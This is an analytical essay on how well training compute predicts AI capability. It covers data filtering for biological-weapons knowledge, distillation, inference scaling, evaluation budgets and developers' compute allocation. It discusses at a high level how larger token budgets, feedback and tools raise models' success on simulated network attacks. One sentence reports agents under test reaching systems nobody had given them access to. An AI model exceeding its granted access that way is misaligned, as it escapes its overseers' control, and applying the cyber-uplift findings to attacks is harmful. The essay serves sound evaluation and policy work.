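Chinchilla's developer changed the amount of training data, while O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, changed the content of the data and kept nearly everything else the same. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP per run. Before training some of the models, they removed documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

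A first filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of technical keywords. The strict version discarded everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the documents flagged in the final stage to a small trained classifier, which put some of them back. The models trained on filtered data went through some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Every version of the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

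| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology relevant to weapons, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| The same subject, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25% on both biology tests. The filtered models scored at or barely above that level when they couldn't compare the answer options, and filtering hardly changed their general scores. Some of their remaining score on the multiple-choice test may come from skill at spotting likely answers. Before the researchers removed questions that could be answered without knowing the biology, always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

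When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, the models relearned it far less readily than models with earlier safeguards did. But the filtered models could use the information when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed.

The experiment's questions test only factual knowledge related to biological weapons, which is much less than the ability to make one. The models are also small, and a frontier model might work out more of the missing facts from the text that remains. Still, the models all have the same FLOP count, so any forecast based only on that count would have been the same for each of them.

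Leading developers' models show milder differences of the same kind. Ho and colleagues could predict most benchmark scores fairly well from a single capability number, but several Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for programming and Google more for images. A single number, whether for capability or compute, predicts a model's average performance better than its strongest skill.

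### Compute spent on other models

A developer can also make a model more capable with compute that isn't counted in that model's training total. The usual method is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, which provides more information than the single token that followed in the text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to an analysis by Epoch AI with contributors from Google DeepMind. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth.

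The total compute behind a distilled model includes training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the probabilities the student learns from. Rules on training compute typically count only the student's training. By that measure, DistilBERT looks more than thirty times as efficient as its teacher, although nobody could have made it without training the teacher first.

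Synthetic data works similarly, except that the student learns from the other model's finished text instead of its probabilities. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's executive order didn't. Counting only the generation leaves out the much larger amount of compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

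Because synthetic data requires only a model's answers, a company can collect it from a competitor's public service. In early 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to do this to its Claude models on a large scale. The accusation comes from a competitor and doesn't establish how much MiniMax's models gained. If it is true, some of those models' ability came from Anthropic's training runs, and an estimate based on MiniMax's chips would leave that ability out.

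Reward models, separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, are a third source. A developer may generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI's researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a general-purpose checking system. The compute used to build a reward model affects what the final model learns, but current rules don't count it.

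These omissions matter less for a forecast of the industry's frontier than for an estimate of a small distilled model, whose compute count can be too low by a factor of thirty or more. Distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but, as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't by itself surpass what the largest runs have achieved. Some developer still has to train the teacher model, and a count of the whole industry's compute will include that run.

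### From loss to success at a task

All of these cases complicate the link between compute and capability. That link holds only if compute predicts loss and loss predicts what the model can do.

The first part is fairly secure. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found regular scaling laws even in models with 4 million parameters, provided they tuned the training settings thoroughly. They saw no trend when they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, but obtained an accurate law with 256. Some earlier failures to find scaling laws in small models may therefore reflect poor tuning.

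Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with the same loss had the same abilities, even when their designs differed, as long as they had trained on the same data. That condition makes *Deep Ignorance* a difficult case for forecasts from compute, because its filtered and unfiltered models trained on different data.

Even with the data fixed, performance can rise unevenly as loss falls smoothly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models score near chance until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply, a pattern known as emergence. If abilities appear this way, they can't be predicted from the results of small models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks.

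A task might count as solved only if ten tokens in a row are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it solves the task with probability p^10. That is about 3% at p = 0.7, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99. Accuracy on single tokens improves steadily, while success at the whole task seems to appear suddenly. A forecaster who measures single-token accuracy can predict the improvement.

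This helps less with long tasks, because small errors in the forecast compound. If a task takes 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, while one at 98% succeeds in only 13%. An error of one percentage point in the per-step forecast therefore puts the forecast for the whole task off by nearly a factor of three. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), reviewing this dispute in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, also point out that some jumps remain however researchers score the task.

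One study re-examined 46 tasks to see how often performance follows a smooth curve. The tasks came from an earlier study that had reported such curves to be reliable. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

Results also depended on the details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, where performance on three of them followed a different pattern. Performance on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other. On one question-answering task, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

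The 39% figure probably understates how predictable capable models are. One of the three tasks seemed to have no trend only because the second study's models, which had at most a billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared in the study with the wider range. Some of the other 28 tasks may also have been too hard for the models that attempted them. But forecasters often want to know about tasks like these, which no current model can do.

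### How large a difference in compute has to be

A developer with settled methods and data can predict a model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Compute is a much less reliable guide across developers, because their efficiency can differ by a factor of 61. A model trained with ten times the compute of another from the same year may therefore still be worse, but one trained with a thousand times the compute is almost certainly better.

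The comparison also has to allow for the models' ages. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a new model can match one from about two years earlier that used ten times as much compute. At sixfold a year, the gap is about 15 months, and at tenfold it is one year. FLOP counts are therefore a poor guide to how a 2023 model compares with a 2026 model, unless the counts differ by several orders of magnitude.

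Training compute best predicts a model's average performance over many tasks and its performance on tasks that smaller models already complete some of the time. It predicts much less about abilities that depend on a small part of the training data, such as dangerous knowledge of biology, or about long tasks in which one mistake causes failure, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a FLOP count for the abilities that concern them most.

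## What post-training, inference budgets and tools add

Training compute is also an incomplete measure of capability, because the same pre-trained model can pass or fail a test depending on its post-training, inference budget and tools. An outsider who wants to know what the model could do has to know how much these can change the result.

### From GPT-4o to o1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI compared o1 in its "high" setting with GPT-4o, the chat model OpenAI probably built it from. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection from math competitions. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same compute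 spent on further pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

OpenAI trained o1 to reason, and o1 then used more computation on each question. The comparison includes both changes, but the 10% figure covers only the training.

Two charts in OpenAI's announcement show these effects separately on competition mathematics. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew from them. About 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from roughly 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from roughly 20% to 80%. Because the gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, Ord estimated that matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI is sceptical of that figure because the charts had only a few data points and no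 numbers on the compute axis, and because training methods have probably improved since. But it agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by enabling models to use longer outputs well. If so, some of the gain from post-training appears only when someone pays for longer outputs.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar jump in a more recent model in 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests of a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks. The earlier checkpoint had completed an attack on one of them. The newer one completed attacks on both, succeeding on the harder network in three of ten attempts. Any single capability score for Mythos Preview would soon have been out of date, even though Anthropic hadn't announced a new model.

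### Longer attempts and more attempts

A running model can use extra compute to work longer on one attempt, which researchers call serial scaling, or to make several separate attempts, which they call parallel scaling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 92%. But the user still has to recognise a successful one. That is easy when the output is a program that can be checked against a set of tests, and much harder when it is medical advice.

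Search in board games shows how much computation can add to a trained model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes DeepMind's Go system, AlphaGo Zero. When the trained network chose moves directly, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When the system also searched through possible continuations, its rating was 5,185, far above the best human players, who are rated in the low 3,000s. Go is unusually favourable to search because the rules are fixed and every game has a clear winner.

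Language models' success rate on large sets of tasks often rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain this pattern by looking at individual tasks, where a model tends to go from failure to success within a narrow range of budgets on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the budgets they need are spread evenly on that scale from 10,000 to 100 million tokens. Every tenfold increase in budget then lets the model solve another 25 tasks, so the total rises smoothly even though the change on each task is abrupt.

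*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same logarithmic pattern from a mathematical model that treats reasoning as a random path through a network of skills. In this model, the best way to use compute depends on how hard the task is and how capable the model already is. Neither explanation guarantees that the pattern will continue. If the remaining tasks require a skill that the model lacks, more compute won't help, and this may not be visible in the earlier part of the curve.

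### Ord's challenge to training-compute thresholds

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens rules that select models by training compute. He cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. It stays below the European and American training-compute thresholds, even though it performs like a model above both.

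This would be a very expensive way to run a popular product. If every task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. But someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few tasks done well, and could use 100,000 times as much compute on them. A company's total supply of inference compute therefore limits widespread use much more than it limits this kind of misuse.

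Ord does not want regulators to abandon thresholds. He accepts that current methods often reach a plateau that more compute can't overcome, and that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. But the plateaus can move. OpenAI demonstrated o3, the successor to o1, with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used. Ord suggests that regulators could set a lower threshold for models trained to use large inference budgets, although this would complicate the rules.

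Ord also describes a way for inference compute to improve the next model. In training, AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves it would choose after a search. The improved network then ran new searches to learn from, and this cycle repeated over 29 million games. A language model might similarly learn to give immediately the answers an earlier version reached only after long reasoning. Ord thinks it is unclear whether this would work, and in October 2025 he noted that no developer appeared to have done it successfully. The European count of training compute would include this work, but outsiders might not learn how capable the model had become until its release.

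### The price of an order of magnitude

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests Ord's argument using public benchmark results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and training-compute estimates from Epoch AI. The post came out of a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results into ranges by the number of tokens each model produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each range.

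On all four benchmarks he examined in this way, the average score rose more slowly as token use increased, and eventually levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute also scored higher at the same token use. He concludes that top performance still requires both training and inference compute, and that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

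The post's own example gives a lower figure than 1.4 orders of magnitude. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for a whole run of the test, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. According to the post's appendix, the 1.4 came from this same comparison, so it may be an error.

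Tokens also aren't the same as compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, as Chinchilla's ratio implies, the smaller model can generate 14 times as many tokens with only about 4.5 times as much compute. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI, which both Ord and Ruiloba Portilla cite, was 10 to 100 times as much. Making up for a tenfold difference in training compute could therefore take anywhere from about 5 to 100 times as much inference compute.

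Ord's example needs three orders of magnitude. That would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at the rate implied by the GPQA scores, or about 16,000 times as many at the rate stated in the post. His figure of 10,000 is within that range. But the GPQA comparison covers only one order of magnitude, and the smaller model might plateau long before the third.

The comparison also mixes models with different designs and release dates. Two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a fairer comparison. The larger one used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every level of token use. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller model, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. These estimates come from only two settings per model, but they are a good reason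 to doubt that the same trade-off between training compute and tokens applies to all tasks.

A more basic problem with the plateaus is that most points in Ruiloba Portilla's data represent different models that used different numbers of tokens, so a falling average may only mean that some weak models produce long outputs. To find where a particular model stops improving, researchers have to test that model with larger and larger token budgets.

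### The same models with larger budgets

For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

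These are the average improvements from the largest budget in common use to the one in the experiment. The last column adjusts for how much the budget grew.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
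| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Before the adjustment, TerminalBench looks unresponsive because its usual budget was already almost as large as the experiment's. HealthBench really did respond very little, at least to this method. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

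McFadyen and colleagues also examined earlier AISI results on 71 short hacking tasks, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau on longer simulated attacks. Ruiloba Portilla is right that returns diminish, but when they run out depends on the task. This seems to happen late for hacking, one of the abilities that most concern regulators.

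Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether their answers were correct, but only 9 when they were not told. An attacker often gets this kind of feedback because a break-in either works or fails, but a scientist with an open research question usually doesn't.

How a user divides the inference budget also matters. Splitting the tokens from one long attempt among ten shorter ones raised the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the chance rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with the shorter attempts.

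### What a score leaves out

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out the most a model can do. It includes finding good instructions, allowing enough tokens and attempts, and connecting suitable tools. If the evaluator does this badly, the model may fail at tasks it is able to do.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) tested an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools) on building simulations of electrical circuits. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, the agent passed one of 48 runs, because it usually reached the limit before it wrote anything. With a limit of 230,000, it passed 32 of 62. In four more runs, the instructions still gave the lower limit but the software enforced the higher one, and all four passed. An evaluator who reported only the first result would have put the agent's success rate at 2% instead of about 50%.

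AISI has found the same kind of error in measurements of the most advanced systems. In its *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set, as AISI described it in May, took a person 12 hours. The estimated trend in progress across models from the preceding year was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the larger budget.

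AISI chose the lower limit because it needed to compare new models with old ones, and without the limit the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A low limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, as long as readers don't mistake the result for the most a model can do.

A single run is fairly cheap even with a large token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A full evaluation is expensive because it requires many tasks and several runs of each, but an attacker interested in one target doesn't have to pay for all of those runs.

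A score can also overstate how capable a model is in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. A reader therefore needs to know the token budget, the number of attempts, and who or what picked the best one.

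The same caution applies to AISI's results from December 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed Zero Energy, a simulated attack on a company with sensitive research. AISI spent five months preparing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for an undefended network, since more compute or better tools could only have helped. But the simulated company had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally block such requests, so the result may overstate what a customer could do to a well-defended company.

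### Larger tasks or more spending per task

A new model may use more tokens than the last one because it is completing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by Ryan Greenblatt, separates this from spending more on the same task. Greenblatt compares the model's cost with the cost of having a person do the task. If a model uses twice as much compute on a task that takes a person twice as long, its cost is the same fraction of the human cost. He reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from increasing that fraction.

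The distinction matters for forecasting because the second kind of gain is limited. Once a model costs as much as a person, there is usually little reason to spend more on it. Gains from better models that complete longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost don't have this limit. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but he illustrates the idea with invented data.

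AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for hacking and software tasks with the fewest tokens any model used to succeed. Tokens rose roughly as the 0.7 to 1.0 power of human time, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needed 5 to 10 times as many. That fits Greenblatt's picture well. But AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which imply a much steeper rise, so the exponent needs confirmation.

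AISI's longer time horizon at the higher token limit reflects both kinds of gain. The token budget grew 20-fold and the time horizon sevenfold, so the number of tokens allowed per hour of human work rose almost threefold. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the budget increase went to longer tasks and one third to more tokens per hour of work. There was ample room to spend more on both because runs cost much less than expert labour. If an expert costs $100 an hour, 14 hours of work costs $1,400, while AISI's most expensive run in March cost less than $60, although newer models may cost more.

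AI agents eventually benefit less from additional compute than people do from additional time. METR (2026) depicts an AI agent's score leveling off sooner than a person's as spending increases, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that, after an early period of faster improvement, coding agents such as Claude Code gained no more from continued work than they would have from starting again several times and keeping the best result. Expert human contestants kept improving faster than that.

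One reason may be that agents seldom change their approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that trained other models to improve them. Giving the agents more tokens clearly improved the models' results on easier problems. But on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, about 14 million more tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, although they needed a different one.

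The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance also falls quickly. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath. This took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Ruiloba Portilla's median for a combined benchmark index is a factor of 73 a year, but his other ways of averaging give factors from 27 to about 32,000, so his data can't establish a rate. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $2,000 in two years. Evaluators who ignore very large budgets because few people can afford them now will soon have to reconsider.

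### What a list of tools can show

Without tools, a language model can only produce text. A programming environment lets it calculate exactly and run the code it writes, a search engine supplies facts that were missing from its training data, and a network connection lets it act on other computers. Tools also help it find mistakes. In the earlier example, a model that gets 1% of its steps wrong completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If automatic tests let it catch and correct nine errors in ten, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

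Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without them, for the same training compute. Another of its examples is Anthropic's Claude Code, where access to files, databases and other software makes the underlying model a far better programming assistant. A FLOP count doesn't capture these gains.

How much a tool adds depends on the task and on the model's skill. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on both attacking and defending computer systems. The attackers' success rose steadily as they spent more. In defence, the strongest models had nearly reached their best results after using their tools about 20 times, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used its tools more than 100 times and still did worse. Someone who knew only which tools the agents had couldn't have predicted the difference between attack and defence or the difference between models.

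As with other resources, an outsider can learn more from the tools a model lacks than from the tools it has, especially in the physical world. A model with no connection to laboratory equipment can't grow bacteria, though it may be able to advise a person who can. A missing software tool is much weaker evidence of a limit, because an agent with a programming environment can write many of the tools it lacks, and internet access may let it download others. General tools also don't reveal a purpose, since a web browser is equally useful for market research and for choosing a target.

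The list of tools an agent is given isn't a firm limit either. In 2026, agents under test at several organisations, including AISI, reached systems that nobody had given them access to. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's response. To find out what a determined user could do with a model, an evaluator has to connect the tools that user would add, set a budget the user could afford, and run the test. Choosing those tools and that budget requires some idea of the user's purpose.

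## How the division of compute changes what comes next

A developer has to divide its chips among uses long before it has a finished model to test. This division affects the next model it trains and what it can afford afterwards.

### One cluster under three plans

The cluster of 100,000 H100s discussed earlier could complete a single training run of about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the developer gives a tenth of the chips to the final run and the rest to experiments, the final run will be a tenth of that size. If the developer uses every chip to serve customers, the cluster will train no new model.

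| Plan for the 90 days | Final training run | Above the European 10^25? | Above the American 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips on one run | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth on the final run, the rest on experiments | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| All chips serving customers | None | No | No |

An outsider who knew only the number of chips couldn't tell whether the developer would build another model, or which rules would apply to it.

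Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that the model from the single large run should have a time horizon nearly three times as long as the model from the smaller run, if both use the same algorithms. But the developer with the smaller run has used nine tenths of its chips to look for better methods. It would need one to two years of ordinary algorithmic progress to make up the tenfold difference in training compute. Three months of experiments probably won't produce that much progress, but what the developer learns will help with every later run.

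The plan that trains nothing also affects later models, because revenue from customers can fund their training. At about $2 an hour for an H100, which Epoch AI treats as the general industry price, 90 days on this cluster cost about $430 million. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving. At the same ratio, the cluster would earn about $3 billion, enough to rent it for another year and a half if the developer had no other costs. Few developers have that much demand, but one that does may be able to pay for a much larger training run the following year.

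### How much goes to final runs

Real developers come closest to the plan that gives a tenth of the chips to the final run. Denain and Wu estimated the final run's share for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
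| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations went into each company's released models, converted them into chip-hours, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3. Companies pay for a run some months before releasing the model, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months that began one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing the utilisation, the price and any unknown run sizes from plausible ranges.

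The method is less precise than the decimals suggest. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's total spending on research compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's training runs but couldn't remove the experiments that went into them.

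The OpenAI figure comes from investor documents that journalists saw, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total. If the company spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would be about 8%.

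The cost of the final runs is less certain. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5, the largest of them, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The run cost about $130 million if every low estimate is right, including the price, and nearly $1.2 billion if every high one is. That is between 3% and 24% of the research budget, although the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

We can therefore be fairly confident that final runs took a minority of research compute at all three companies, but much less confident that they took a tenth. This may be good enough for a long-range forecaster. If the true share is between 5% and 25%, a forecaster who assumes 10% will be wrong by a factor of 2.5 at most, while one who assumes that the whole research budget goes to one run will be wrong by a factor of 4 to 20. A forecaster can avoid most of the larger error by knowing how the industry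 usually behaves, without seeing any particular company's plan.

Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about whether companies behind the frontier give a larger share of their compute to final runs, because the data cover only three companies and the ranges are wide. These companies might be expected to do so, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

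### How quickly the split changes

The way companies divided their compute in the past is a useful guide only while they keep to it, and the two companies with the best data have moved in opposite directions. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, about 26% of its compute spending by Epoch AI's figures. In 2025 inference was roughly half. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled over that year while the research share fell from about 74% to 50%, its research compute would have grown only about 2.7-fold.

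Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of the later total went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The share spent on serving customers fell even though revenue grew 14-fold, partly because Anthropic had more demand than it could meet. The drop may therefore reflect a shortage of chips as well as a decision about research.

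Growth in total compute spending matters more than these changes in how it is divided. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, or 3.8-fold, and its spending on training, research and internal use rose about 4.9-fold. If the company had kept its 2025 split, it would have spent about $4.6 billion on those activities instead of $5.9 billion. A forecaster who predicted the total correctly but assumed no change in the split would have underestimated spending on those activities by about 22%, a small error compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of compute holdings.

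### What five developers can show

If equal holdings usually led to equal results, then developers with more compute should usually have better models. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, two of which appeared earlier, allow a rough comparison:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
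| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

On these medians, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should have led in 2026. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) judged in May that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at programming with AI agents, while Meta was spending heavily to catch up. Anthropic had apparently overtaken DeepMind, which had a third more compute.

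This is weak evidence against the compute view. The ranges for the four largest developers all overlap from 1.25 to 1.64 million, so DeepMind may have had less compute than Anthropic. The errors are probably related, though, since Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. The totals also include chips that serve customers. If Anthropic had already devoted 66% of its compute to research and internal use, and OpenAI about 50% to research, OpenAI's lead of nearly 50% in total compute would have been only about 11% in research compute.

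The estimates also cover too narrow a range of compute. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If both used the same methods and divided their compute the same way, that difference would give OpenAI a time horizon about 1.6 times as long, according to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. That is less than five months of progress at the long-run rate. Developers' methods can change the compute needed for a given result by far more than a factor of 2.8. So the compute view doesn't predict large differences among these five companies, and an unexpected order hardly counts against it.

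Even if the developers finished in the expected order, that would not prove much either. Five developers can finish in 120 different orders, and five of those either match the compute ranking or differ from it by a single swap of neighbours. A match that close would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That would be suggestive if the compute ranking were reliable, but nobody knows the true ranking.

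### Colossus 1

These estimates count the compute that developers use, which can be very different from the compute they own. At the end of 2025, Google owned about five million H100-equivalents and Meta about 2.3 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little, so a ranking by ownership would have put two of the leading developers at the bottom. In 2026, one of the best-known AI data centres changed users while its ownership stayed the same.

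xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis mainly for its own model, Grok. The site grew from the 100,000 H100s used in the earlier example to more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips of several kinds, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. In early 2026 xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. That May, Anthropic announced that it would take all of the site's capacity, though Musk had called the company "misanthropic" and "evil" earlier in the year. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that he changed his mind after spending time with its senior staff.

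The agreements also covered part of a newer site, Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity grew, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either company could leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds, citing the final prospectus, that neither could give notice during the first three months. That fits Musk's description of the deal as a 180-day lease. He also wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

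Anthropic planned to use the site mainly to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes higher usage limits for Claude Code and an end to peak-hour restrictions for some subscribers.

A technical explanation appeared in June, when Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away and had run into delays. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays this report and also mentions ageing network equipment and the mix of chip generations. SpaceX's newer sites use a single generation, Blackwell.

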